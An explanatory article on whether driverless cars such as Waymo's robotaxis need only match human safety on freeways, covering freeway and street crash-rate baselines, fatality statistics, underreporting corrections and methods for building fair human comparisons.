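# Is Human-Level Safety Enough for Self-Driving Cars? Freeways, Streets and the Human Baseline

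## The question and the measures behind it

In a driverless car, a computer drives and no person is ready to take over. Engineers, regulators and the companies that run these cars usually judge them by comparing their crashes per mile with those of human drivers. People crash much less per mile on freeways than on city streets, so a car that crashes equally rarely on both can look far safer than people on streets but only about as safe as people on freeways. If people already drive well on freeways, is it enough for a driverless car to match them there, or must it be several times safer?

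Driverless taxis built their safety record on city streets, and whether human-level safety is enough became a practical question when they moved onto freeways. In November 2025 Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began offering the public driverless rides that include freeways in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. It was the first robotaxi provider in the country to do so, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport* reported that employees and their guests had already been taking freeway rides for more than a year.

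Engineers had long expected self-driving cars to handle freeways before streets. A car on a freeway mostly has to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead, and it seldom meets pedestrians, cyclists or four-way intersections. Lee (2025), in *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service*, points out that many self-driving projects started on freeways for this reason, and that Google's cars could already drive on them in 2013 with an employee watching. Removing the employee was the hard part. Until Waymo could do that, its cars used slower street routes. In a 2023 race across the Phoenix area that Lee describes, a Tesla on Interstate 10 covered 21 miles in about 26 minutes, while a Waymo car on the streets needed nearly 55.

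Waymo's freeway service was interrupted twice in its first year. According to Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026), Waymo paused the service in May 2026 after several cars drove into construction closures, and began to restore it in late July. On November 5, three cars entered another closure, on US Route 101 south of San Francisco, and the next day a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, as the Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), and the company suspended freeway driving in its other markets too. Freeway service had covered five of the 13 areas where Waymo operates, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).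 Street service continued. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) quotes Andrew Hawkins of The Verge, who wrote that "Waymo has flipped that script," referring to the old assumption that freeways would be easy and cities hard.

Waymo said its cars' encounters with construction zones on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. If so, they add nothing to a crash rate, however dangerous it may be for a car to drive among road workers. California acted on a hazard, but the statistics used in most of the debate count only crashes.

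Those statistics also come mainly from streets. Waymo has published a comparison with human drivers that covers more than 270 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the vehicle) through June 2026, but its human crash rates are Waymo's estimates for surface streets. The company reports a large safety margin over people on streets, which doesn't show how its cars compare with people on freeways. In an older Science News article, *When it comes to self-driving cars, what's safe enough?*, Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman argued that self-driving cars should be perhaps ten times safer than the average human before they get approval, because testing cannot cover every strange event on the road. On freeways, where the human crash rate is already low, they would have to reach one tenth of that rate.

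### Automated driving and driver assistance

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of the driving within set conditions. The usual scale comes from SAE, an engineering society, and has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a person watches the road and remains responsible. At Level 4, the system drives itself within its limits, such as inside a certain city, and doesn't need a person to take over. Waymo's taxis are Level 4. In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) count a system as an ADS only if no human, in the car or at a remote desk, can take over the moment-to-moment driving. All five of them work at Waymo, and their paper presents the first human crash rates built for judging driverless cars on freeways.

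Crashes at Level 2 and Level 4 are different kinds of evidence. When a car with driver assistance goes a million miles without a crash, the person at the wheel may have prevented several, so the record reflects both car and driver. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* makes this point about Tesla's driver-assistance system, under which the human is still part of the safety system. Federal crash reporting also distinguishes the two. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes of vehicles with an ADS or with Level 2 assistance, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains. Calculating a crash rate also requires mileage, which Scanlon and colleagues note operators need not disclose, though at least one does so routinely.

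### Freeways and surface streets

People mix up highways, freeways and interstates in everyday speech, so researchers rely on the road classes of the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). Its *Highway Functional Classification Concepts, Criteria and Procedures* (2023) sorts roads by purpose. Some move traffic over long distances, others give access to the houses and shops alongside, and most do a bit of both.

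Interstates are at the long-distance end of the road classification. The Secretary of Transportation designates them, so it is clear which roads qualify. Roads in the next class, "other freeways and expressways", look much the same. A barrier usually separates the two directions, and drivers get on and off by ramps or at a very few ordinary intersections. Below these come the other arterials, then the collectors, which gather traffic from neighborhoods and feed it to the arterials, and finally local roads. Scanlon and colleagues count the top two classes as freeways and every other public road as a surface street.

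Freeways make up a tiny part of the road network but carry much of its traffic. According to *General Guidelines for Roadway Functional Classification* (2026), a planning sheet from Delaware's Dover/Kent MPO, interstates typically account for 1–2% of road length in urban areas and carry 35,000 to 129,000 vehicles a day, while local roads account for 67–76% of the length and carry 80 to 700 vehicles a day.

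"Surface street" therefore covers very different roads. US 290 through Giddings, Texas, is one of the two most direct routes between Austin and Houston, and FHWA classes it as an arterial because so much of its traffic is traveling long distances. But it also has driveways, many crossings and speed limits as low as 35 miles per hour, so it counts as a surface street, as does a quiet cul-de-sac.

Some roads also change class along the way. US 101 in California is a freeway for some stretches and a surface street for others, so the road name on a police report is not enough to classify a crash. For such roads, Scanlon and colleagues checked whether each crash's coordinates were within 400 meters of a mapped freeway. FHWA gives a ramp the highest class among the roads it connects, so a freeway exit counts as freeway even where it ends at a traffic light.

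### Crashed vehicles, deaths and severity

The main measure in this field is the crashed-vehicle rate, which is the number of vehicles that crash divided by the miles driven, usually given per million miles. If people drive 100 million miles and have 60 two-car crashes and 40 single-car crashes, they have 1.0 crashes per million miles but 1.6 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless fleet's count goes up by one each time one of its own cars crashes, whoever was at fault and however many other vehicles were involved, so its rate should be compared with the human figure of 1.6. Scanlon and colleagues found that several earlier studies used crashes per mile for human drivers instead, which makes human drivers look safer than they are in the comparison.

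The fatality rate counts people killed, usually per 100 million miles. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* gives 42,795 traffic deaths in the United States in 2022 over about 3.2 trillion miles, or about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles. The fatality rate is not interchangeable with the crashed-vehicle rate, even when both concern fatal crashes, because a collision of two cars that kills three people adds three deaths to the first and two vehicles to the second.

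A crash can mean a scraped bumper or a funeral, so every rate needs a severity level. Scanlon and colleagues use five.

| Severity level | What puts a crash in it |
|---|---|
| Police-reported | The crash is in the state's police records |
| Any injury | Someone reportedly suffered an injury, however slight |
| Airbag deployment | An airbag went off in at least one of the vehicles |
| Serious injury or worse | Someone died or had a suspected serious injury |
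| Fatal | Someone died |

Every vehicle in a crash is classified by the crash's worst outcome. If four cars collide and one airbag goes off, all four count as vehicles in an airbag crash. The injury levels also overlap, so a fatal crash also counts as a serious-injury crash, an any-injury crash and a police-reported one. Rates fall steeply as severity rises. On Phoenix freeways in 2023, passenger vehicles were in airbag crashes about 0.36 times per million miles and in fatal crashes about 0.005 times, a ratio of roughly 70 to 1.

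A safety claim is close to meaningless if it leaves out the severity level of the crashes it counts. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Kusano and colleagues of Waymo's first 7.1 million rider-only miles. In that study, the fleet's crashed-vehicle rate was 80% below the human rate for crashes with any injury and 55% below it for police-reported crashes. Scanlon and colleagues advise against judging safety by police-reported crashes because so many minor human crashes are never reported to the police.

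### Percentages, multiples and injuries avoided

To compare a fleet with people, Scanlon and colleagues divide the fleet's rate by the human rate and subtract one. An imaginary fleet that drives 10 million miles on Atlanta's freeways and has six cars in injury crashes has a rate of 0.6 per million miles. They estimate the human rate there at 2.4, and 0.6 ÷ 2.4 − 1 = −0.75, a 75% reduction. People would have had 24 vehicles in such crashes over the same distance, 18 more than the fleet. If the fleet drove exactly as well in Phoenix, where the human rate on freeways is 0.7, the reduction would be only 14%, and people would have had just one more vehicle in injury crashes than the fleet.

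Companies and journalists also express reductions as multiples. A 90% reduction leaves one tenth of the crashes, so "90% fewer" and "ten times safer" are the same claim. In general, the multiple is 1 ÷ (1 − reduction), so 50% fewer crashes is twice as safe and 80% fewer is five times as safe. Waymo uses both forms in its summary of its data through June 2026, which reports "95% fewer (20x fewer)" crashes with serious injuries or worse. Going from a 90% reduction to a 95% reduction halves the remaining crashes, even though the percentages differ by only five points.

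Both forms are relative, so they give the improvement as a share of the human rate but not the rate itself. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that, through March 2026, Waymo's cars had 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than people would have had, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. That was 45 fewer serious-injury crashes (47 on Waymo's own dashboard) and 707 fewer crashes with any injury. The larger percentage goes with the much smaller count because serious crashes are rare to begin with. The counts alone do not settle which gain matters more, since a serious injury is worse than a minor one.

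The ranking of road types can also reverse depending on the measure. Scanlon and colleagues cite national fatality rates for 2023 of 1.60 deaths per 100 million miles on surface streets and 0.59 on freeways. If driverless cars halved the death rate on streets and cut it by 90% on freeways, they would be twice as safe as people on streets and ten times as safe on freeways. But they would avoid 0.80 deaths per 100 million miles on streets and only 0.53 on freeways. Even eliminating freeway deaths altogether would avoid only 0.59, less than halving the street rate would.

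These savings are per mile, so the ranking can reverse again depending on how far the cars drive on each type of road. If the same cars drove twice as far on freeways as on streets, they would avoid 1.06 deaths on freeways for every 0.80 on streets.

Another measure is the risk that remains. Self-driving cars that only matched human drivers on freeways would prevent no deaths there, leaving 0.59 deaths per 100 million miles. Halving the death rate on streets would still leave 0.80, so the freeway rate would be lower even without any improvement.

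## Human crash rates on freeways and on streets

In 2023, the national death rate was 0.59 per 100 million miles on freeways and 1.60 on surface streets, 2.7 times as high. Scanlon and colleagues took both rates from FHWA, which counts the deaths of motorcyclists, truck drivers and pedestrians as well as people in cars. The rates therefore measure well how dangerous each kind of road is for everyone on it, but measure less precisely how well people drive ordinary cars there.

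FHWA has since published figures for 2024. Dividing the deaths in FHWA's *Persons Fatally Injured in Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2026) by the miles in FHWA's *Functional System Travel* (2025) gives 0.56 deaths per 100 million miles on freeways and 1.51 on streets. Both rates fell 5–6% from the year before, so the street rate is still 2.7 times the freeway rate. Freeways carried 35% of the miles and had about a sixth of the deaths.

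The gap was a little narrower in 2022, when the death rate per 100 million miles was 0.68 on freeways and 1.69 on streets, a factor of 2.5. These rates use deaths from FHWA's *Persons Fatally Injured in Motor Vehicle Crashes, 1980–2023* (2025) and miles from FHWA's *Annual Vehicle-Miles of Travel, 1980–2023*. Between 2022 and 2024 the death rate fell 18% on freeways and 10% on streets. Part of the drop probably came from the end of a pandemic surge, in which yearly freeway deaths rose from 6,183 in 2019 to 7,683 in 2021.

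The decline seems to be continuing. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the death rate for all roads at 1.10 in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. A driverless fleet that matched the human freeway death rate of 2022 and stayed at that rate would have been about 22% worse than human drivers on freeways in 2024.

### Differences within each group

FHWA's seven road classes, each split into rural and urban, had the following death rates in 2024.

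| Road class | Rural: deaths per 100 million miles | Urban: deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Interstates | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Other freeways and expressways | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Other principal arterials | 1.80 | 1.67 |
| Minor arterials | 2.10 | 1.45 |
| Major collectors | 2.24 | 1.15 |
| Minor collectors | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| Local roads | 1.57 | 0.60 |

Fatality rates vary little among freeways, from 0.50 to 0.66. Street rates range from 0.60 to 2.24, so the worst class of street is nearly four times as deadly per mile as the best.

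Scanlon and colleagues note that local roads had a surprisingly low rate in 2023, 0.94, which was only 58% of the average for streets. The 2024 rate was 0.89, which combines 0.60 on quiet city streets with 1.57 on rural local roads. A mile on an urban residential street was therefore about as safe as a mile on a freeway, and slightly safer than one on a rural interstate. The rates for local roads are less certain than the others because states use models to estimate traffic there.

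Most deaths happen on arterials, the busy through roads with traffic lights and driveways. In 2024, arterials other than freeways carried 38% of the miles and accounted for 53% of the deaths, with a death rate of 1.67. FHWA's *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026) gives a lower rate for arterials, 1.14, because it also counts interstates as arterials, and their rate was only 0.57.

Robotaxis work in cities, so the urban rates matter most for them. In 2024, urban freeways had 0.52 deaths per 100 million miles and urban streets had 1.30, which is 2.5 times as many. In rural areas the rates were 0.65 and 1.95, a factor of 3.0. The national factor of 2.7 therefore slightly overstates how much safer freeways are than streets in cities.

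### Why fewer people die per mile on freeways

Freeways have no intersections, so drivers don't turn left in front of oncoming cars or run red lights into the side of other vehicles. The two directions of traffic are kept apart, few people are on foot, and vehicles travel at similar speeds. Most freeway crashes are therefore rear-end collisions, sideswipes during lane changes, or vehicles leaving the road.

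Crashes are rarer on freeways, but a given mistake can have a much worse result because cars are moving faster. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so at 70 miles per hour it carries four times the energy it has at 35. A driver who looks away for two seconds at 70 travels about 205 feet.

The death rates by road class fit this account quite well. The rate is near 0.6 both on freeways, where speeds are high but few paths cross, and on urban local streets, where many paths cross but speeds are low. It is around 2 on rural arterials and collectors, which combine high speeds with driveways, junctions and oncoming traffic. This isn't proof, because rural roads differ from city streets in other ways too, such as how long an ambulance takes to arrive.

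Texas publishes figures that come closer to isolating the effect of one freeway feature, the divider. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Statewide Traffic Crash Rates 2025* (2026) lists 55 crashes per 100 million miles on rural divided roads with four or more lanes, against 101 on rural undivided ones. In urban areas the rates were 155 and 303, so in both settings divided roads had roughly half the crash rate. The divider can't explain all of the difference, since many of the divided roads are presumably freeways, which also have ramps instead of intersections.

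The Texas data also show how far crashes and deaths can come apart. Urban interstates there had 144 crashes per 100 million miles in 2025 and rural interstates had 47, so the urban ones had three times as many. But the death rate, which can be worked out from FHWA's 2024 tables, was lower on the urban interstates, at 0.74 against 0.89. That is about one death for every 190 crashes on urban interstates and one for every 50 on rural ones. (The crashes and the deaths are from neighboring years, so the ratios are approximate.)

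Traffic density probably explains much of this. Nationwide in 2024, FHWA counted about 13,500 vehicles per lane per day on urban interstates and 5,900 on rural ones. Drivers in dense traffic have more cars to hit, but congestion also slows them down, so a city freeway at rush hour has many crashes but relatively few deaths per crash.

### The first freeway baselines for driverless cars

FHWA's death rates are too coarse for judging a fleet in a particular city, and they leave out nonfatal crashes. Until 2025, researchers who built human baselines for driverless cars either combined all roads or covered only streets. Scanlon and colleagues list one exception, a 2016 study by Blanco and colleagues, who used recordings of people's everyday driving. They found that the crash rate on interstates was 20% of the rate in urban driving, but they had no figures for particular places.

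Scanlon and colleagues built freeway baselines for five urban areas where driverless cars were already operating on streets. The areas are Phoenix (Maricopa County), Los Angeles (Los Angeles County), Austin (Travis County), Atlanta (Fulton, DeKalb and Clayton counties) and the stretch from San Francisco to San Jose (San Francisco, San Mateo and Santa Clara counties).

The researchers used public police crash records from Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas for all of 2023. They kept only passenger vehicles in traffic, which excludes parked cars, motorcycles and heavy trucks. When a driver fled before the police could note the type of vehicle, the researchers assumed the same mix of vehicle types as in the area's other crashes. They also raised the number of non-fatal injury crashes to account for those not reported to the police.

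Arizona, Georgia and Texas publish estimates of miles driven by county and road class. California publishes only a total for each county, so the researchers took the freeway miles from a federal database and counted the rest as street miles. These estimates cover all kinds of vehicles, so the researchers multiplied them by passenger vehicles' share of traffic, which FHWA publishes by state and road type.

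Suppose a county's freeways carry 10 billion miles of traffic a year, and passenger vehicles drive 90% of that, or 9 billion miles. If 9,000 passenger vehicles are in injury crashes there that year, the rate is 1.0 per million miles. Leaving out trucks and motorcycles makes a small difference. In earlier work using national data, the same group found that including them lowered the crash rate by about 5%.

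On freeways, the rate for crashes with any injury ranged from 0.7 vehicles per million miles in Phoenix to 2.4 in Atlanta. For crashes in which an airbag deployed, it ranged from 0.36 in Phoenix to 1.03 in Atlanta. For fatal crashes, the paper's results section gives 5 vehicles per billion miles in Phoenix and 14 in Atlanta, but its discussion section gives 4 and 15. Either way, Atlanta's rate is roughly three to four times Phoenix's.

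Atlanta's freeways are probably about three times as dangerous as Phoenix's. Police in different states record minor crashes differently, which could distort the injury figures, but there is little room for judgment about whether an airbag deployed or someone died. In the results section, Atlanta's rate was 2.9 times Phoenix's for airbag crashes and 2.8 times for fatal ones, and it's hard to see how differences in record-keeping would produce two such similar ratios. Scanlon and colleagues don't know why Atlanta's rates are higher. They list possible causes such as traffic density, speed limits, weather, seat belt use and drivers' ages, and say that nobody has yet tested how much each contributes in these areas.

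Scanlon and colleagues published a revised version in an SAE journal in March 2026. Its lowest injury rate is again 0.7, in San Diego, and its highest is 2.3, in Atlanta, so the range has hardly changed.

Surface streets had higher crash rates than freeways in all five areas and at every severity level, but the gap varied a lot across areas. The street rate was 1.7 to 2.8 times the freeway rate for crashes with any injury, and 1.2 to 5.3 times the freeway rate for fatal crashes.

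State figures show that a gap as wide as the upper end is plausible. By FHWA's count of deaths, Arizona had 0.45 deaths per 100 million freeway miles in 2024 and 2.43 per 100 million street miles, or 5.4 times the freeway rate. Its freeway rate was below the national average, and its street rate was far above it. The street rate was 2.5 times the freeway rate in Georgia (1.42 and 0.57) and 2.7 times in California (1.67 and 0.62). Arizona's ratio is somewhat uncertain because 60 of its 1,229 deaths have no recorded road class. If all 60 had happened on freeways, the ratio would drop to 3.6.

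Chance also affects the fatality figures. All of Arizona had only 124 recorded freeway deaths in 2024, so a few bad crashes can noticeably shift a single county's count for one year. The injury rates are steadier because they are based on many more events.

The differences between cities can be larger than the difference between road types. Injury rates on streets were at most 2.8 times those on freeways, so the rate on Phoenix's streets can't have been much above 2.0 per million miles. The rate on Atlanta's freeways was 2.4, so people there were in injury crashes more often per mile than people on ordinary streets in Phoenix. A driverless car that matched people on Atlanta's freeways would have a higher injury crash rate than one that matched people on Phoenix's streets.

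A wider study by much the same group supports this. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, used federal death records and GPS traffic data to calculate how often passenger vehicles were in fatal crashes in the 50 largest US urban areas in 2023. The rate on streets averaged 2.3 times the rate on freeways, but the rate in Memphis, the worst area, was 7.5 times the rate in Boston, the best. On streets alone, Memphis's rate was 8.4 times Boston's, according to Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication. Comparing the extremes of 50 cities with an average isn't quite fair, but how safe people are on a road seems to depend on which city it is in as well as whether it is a freeway.

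Most of the 50 areas had lower rates than the country as a whole, which fits the federal data, where rural areas are deadlier. NHTSA's *Rural/Urban Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.56 deaths per 100 million miles for all rural roads in 2024, down from 1.92 in 2015.

### How the crash mix changes with severity

Rear-end collisions are typical of freeway crashes overall but not of fatal ones. The ranges below are from the five areas that Scanlon and colleagues studied first.

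| Type of freeway crash | Share of police-reported crashes | Share of fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear | 45–53% | 9–23% |
| Lateral, between vehicles side by side | 20–35% | 8–21% |
| Single vehicle | 6–12% | 21–26% |
| Pedestrian | 1% or less | 9–21% |

Another 8–18% of police-reported crashes were secondary crashes, in which a vehicle was not in the first collision but was involved in a later one. Together with the front-to-rear, lateral and single-vehicle types, these made up about 90% or more of police-reported freeway crashes. Among fatal crashes, collisions with an oncoming vehicle accounted for 5–11% and collisions with motorcyclists for 2–6%.

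The shift comes from the difference between how often a type of crash happens and how severe it tends to be. When one car hits another from behind on a freeway, or two touch during a lane change, both are usually moving in the same direction, so the difference in speed may be modest. A car that runs off the road at 65 miles per hour may hit a tree or the end of a guardrail and lose all of its speed at once.

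Freeway crashes are most dangerous for people outside a car. Scanlon and colleagues cite research in which a pedestrian struck at more than 60 miles per hour had over a 75% chance of serious injury, and a motorcyclist had a nearly 50% chance at 60 miles per hour. Pedestrians are rare on freeways, but some people end up there on foot, for instance after their car breaks down. The shares in the table imply that a pedestrian crash is at least nine times as likely to be fatal as the average police-reported freeway crash, while a front-to-rear crash, in which one car hits the back of another, is at most about half as likely to be fatal as the average. A freeway crash that involves a pedestrian is therefore at least 17 times as likely to kill someone as a front-to-rear crash.

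Head-on collisions are also rare on freeways, but they happen when someone enters the wrong way or crosses the median. The two vehicles' speeds then add up. Scanlon and colleagues point out that drivers have very little time to react and few ways to avoid the crash.

This matters for driverless cars because a fleet can build up a meaningful record on minor crashes long before it has one on fatal crashes. A car that keeps a long following distance and never looks away from the road should do well on front-to-rear crashes, which make up about half of all police-reported crashes. Doing well on those crashes would be little evidence of how it handles a wrong-way driver or a person on the shoulder. Scanlon and colleagues warn against assuming that good performance on minor crashes carries over to severe ones. They add that a driverless car will sometimes meet such hazards however well it drives,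 because other people create them.

The two studies differ somewhat on the leading types of fatal freeway crash. In the 50-city study, the top three were single-vehicle, front-to-rear and secondary crashes, and pedestrian crashes were not among them. In the five-area study, front-to-rear and pedestrian crashes had nearly the same range (9–23% and 9–21%). The difference may come from which cities each study included. On streets, the leading types in the 50-city study were pedestrian crashes, collisions between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle crashes.

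### Speeding, seat belts and alcohol

Some freeway deaths have more to do with what drivers and passengers choose to do than with how difficult the driving is. Speeding is the best documented of these choices. NHTSA's *Speeding* reports that 88% of speeding-related deaths in 2023 happened off the interstates. It's tempting to conclude that speeding is mostly a problem on streets. But about 87% of all traffic deaths that year also happened off the interstates, judging by FHWA's count. Speeding therefore plays a part in roughly the same share of deaths on interstates as on other roads. (This comparison leaves out freeways that aren't interstates.)

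Among passenger-vehicle drivers in fatal crashes in 2023, 51% of those who were speeding weren't wearing a seat belt, compared with 21% of those who weren't speeding. These figures are for all roads together. They don't measure how many speeding drivers go without a belt in general, because the data leave out crashes in which a belt saved the driver's life and nobody else died.

If everyone on a freeway wore a seat belt, deaths would fall, but the number of crashes that deploy an airbag would stay about the same. A driverless taxi that never speeds would remove one cause of freeway deaths, but its passengers would still decide whether to wear a belt.

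The evidence on alcohol is less direct. In the 50-city study, Scanlon and colleagues found that the risk of a fatal crash was 6.2 times as high on weekend nights as during the day on weekdays. Drinking is an obvious possible cause, but people driving late on a Saturday are also more tired, it's dark, and emptier roads let them go faster. The figure also combines freeways and streets.

In 2021 the researcher Noah Goodall estimated how often people would crash if they were all sober, rested, attentive and cautious. According to Scanlon and colleagues, he found that such drivers crash at two-thirds the rate of the whole population. If that ratio held on freeways, getting everyone to drive this way would prevent a third of crashes there without any change in skill. But his estimate covers all roads in the country, and the share could well differ on freeways, where drivers face fewer surprises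 and more monotony.

Drinking, tiredness and speed may matter most in single-vehicle freeway crashes, in which a car leaves the road without involving anyone else. These make up 21–26% of fatal freeway crashes in the five areas. Scanlon and colleagues sorted crashes by what hit what, not by the driver's condition, so we can only guess how many of these drivers were drunk, asleep or speeding.

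## How a human baseline is built, and how it misleads

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven, and for human drivers the two figures come from different sources. Police report the crashes, state and federal agencies estimate the miles, and neither group collects its data to judge driverless cars. Scanlon and colleagues had to combine the two to get rates for Phoenix, Atlanta and the other areas, and at each step they made a choice that can shift the result a good deal.

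In the same imaginary county, passenger vehicles drive 9 billion freeway miles a year and 9,000 vehicles are in injury crashes, so the human baseline is 1.0 per million miles. NHTSA estimates that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, so the county's records would list only about 6,120 of the 9,000 vehicles, and researchers would have to estimate the rest. A driverless fleet with a rate of 0.8 on the same freeways would be 20% safer than human drivers.

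Building the baseline differently can make that fleet look much better or much worse. The table uses assumed values of 1.8 vehicles per crash, a third of the county's traffic on freeways, and an injury rate of 2.0 on the county's streets. The rates for Phoenix and Atlanta are actual 2023 figures.

| Baseline | Human rate per million miles | How a fleet with a rate of 0.8 looks |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed vehicles on the county's freeways, corrected for unreported crashes | 1.00 | 20% safer |
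| Crashes instead of crashed vehicles | 0.56 | 44% more dangerous |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 0.68 | 18% more dangerous |
| Average of all the county's roads | 1.67 | 52% safer |
| Phoenix's freeways | 0.7 | 14% more dangerous |
| Atlanta's freeways | 2.4 | 67% safer |

### Counting crashes instead of vehicles

Waymo explains the unit problem with two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. They had one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles. But two vehicles crashed, so the crashed-vehicle rate is 1 per 100 miles. If a driverless car drives 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet, its rate is also 1 per 100 miles. It did as well as the other two cars, but comparing its rate with the 0.5 makes it look twice as dangerous.

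The gap is nearly as large in national figures. In 2022, the United States had 5,930,496 police-reported crashes involving 10,528,849 vehicles. Across 3.2 trillion miles of driving, that makes 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet whose crashed-vehicle rate was judged against the human crash rate would have to crash about 44% less often than people just to look equal to them. The mistake is easy to make because agencies tend to publish the number of crashes and not the number of vehicles. Scanlon and colleagues list six studies from 2015 to 2024 with human baselines that were not crashed-vehicle rates.

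In 2025 a group of researchers from universities, insurers and driverless-car companies published 15 recommendations for comparisons of this kind. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *RAVE checklist*, made matching units a requirement. (RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation.)

Counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles understates how often human drivers crash. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, four times the human rate by one yardstick and eight times by another. The larger multiple came from an estimate that the average American crashes once every 500,000 miles, or 2.0 times per million. That is close to the national rate of 1.9 crashes per million miles, which suggests that the estimate counts crashes rather than vehicles. At the national rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, human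 drivers would have had 2.6 crashed vehicles over the same distance, and the robotaxis would have crashed about five times as often.

Even a factor of five may be too high. Operators of automated cars must report any crash that causes damage, while the 3.3 covers only crashes reported to the police. If police records missed 60% of human crashes, human drivers would have had 6.6 crashed vehicles, and the robotaxis about twice as many. The robotaxis do worse in both comparisons, but how much worse depends heavily on the baseline.

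Counting injured people per mile creates a different distortion. Suppose a collision between two cars injures two people. If one of the cars belongs to the fleet, two injuries are counted against one car's miles, but if both do, the same two injuries are counted against two cars' miles. As a fleet grows, more of its collisions are between its own cars, so its injuries per mile would fall even if each car kept crashing as often as before.

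### Crashes that police never record

NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of injury crashes never reach police records. To correct for this, researchers divide the recorded number by the share that police record, which multiplies damage-only crashes by 2.5 and injury crashes by about 1.47. In its own comparisons, Waymo applies the correction to injury crashes, as Scanlon and colleagues do, but not to airbag crashes, because nobody has estimated how many of those go unreported.

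Driverless cars have almost the opposite problem, because their operators report nearly everything. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Human drivers seldom call the police over such a minor bump. Researchers can address the mismatch by reading the description of each driverless crash and judging whether an ordinary driver would have reported it, as Teoh and Kidd did for Google's cars in 2017. They can also compare only crashes in which an airbag deployed.

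On streets, Waymo's cars have a lower injury crash rate than human drivers, with or without the correction to the human rate. Through June 2026 they were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the corrected human rate of 3.77. Without the correction, the human rate would be roughly 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

When a fleet's injury rate is close to the human rate, though, the correction can determine whether the fleet counts as safer. Scanlon and colleagues' corrected injury rate for Phoenix freeways is 0.7 per million miles, which implies an uncorrected rate of about 0.48. A fleet with a rate of 0.6 would be 14% below the corrected human rate and 26% above the uncorrected one.

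The estimate of unreported crashes is also uncertain. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) cites older figures in which people never report 15% of injury crashes and police fail to log another 9%, for a total of 24% instead of 32%. With 24%, the Phoenix baseline would be about 0.63, and the fleet with a rate of 0.6 would be only 4% safer than people.

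The 32% is also a national figure for all roads. Police are probably more likely to come to a crash that blocks a freeway lane than to one on a side street. If so, the corrected freeway baseline is somewhat too high, which makes driverless cars look safer relative to human drivers than they are.

Missing records can also bias the comparison against driverless cars. San Francisco's health department compared hospital and police records and found that 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants and 28% of severely injured pedestrians were missing from the police reports. Researchers usually assume that counts of serious crashes need no correction for underreporting, which makes human drivers look safer than they are, at least in San Francisco.

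### The wrong road or the wrong city

An average over all roads is too high for freeways and too low for streets. In 2024, the national death rate per 100 million miles was 0.56 on freeways and 1.51 on streets, or about 1.18 overall. Compared with the overall rate, a system that did exactly as well as people on freeways would look 53% safer than people, and one that did exactly as well as people on streets would look 28% more dangerous.

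When a fleet drives on both streets and freeways, a researcher can work out how many crashes people would have had on the same mix. Suppose people have 2.0 crashed vehicles per million miles on streets and 1.0 on freeways, and a fleet drives 8 million miles on streets and 2 million on freeways. People would have had 18 crashed vehicles. If the fleet has 9, its overall crash rate is 50% lower.

The calculation is correct, but it can hide what happens on freeways. If 7 of the 9 crashes were on streets and 2 on freeways, the fleet was 56% safer than human drivers on streets and no safer on freeways. The RAVE checklist also allows assessing each road type separately, which would show how the fleet compares with human drivers on freeways. Waymo says it will do this once it has enough freeway miles for a statistical comparison.

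Scanlon and colleagues use Phoenix and Atlanta to show what happens when the baseline comes from another city. In their example, the human rate is 4 vehicles in fatal crashes per billion miles in Phoenix and 15 in Atlanta. A fleet on Phoenix's freeways with a rate of 15 would seem as safe as people if it were compared with Atlanta's drivers, but it would be more than three times as dangerous as the drivers around it. A fleet in Atlanta with a rate of 5 would look slightly worse than people if it were compared with Phoenix's drivers, even though its rate would be two thirds lower than that of Atlanta's drivers.

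### Reweighting to where the fleet drives

Crash rates also vary within a city, and robotaxis don't drive where everyone else does. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, adjust the human baseline for this. All five authors work at Waymo. They divide each county into map cells of about 1.27 square kilometers and calculate the human crash rate in each. Then they average these rates, giving each cell a weight equal to the number of miles the fleet drove there:

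Adjusted baseline = Σ (fleet miles in cell × human crash rate in cell) ÷ Σ (fleet miles in cell)

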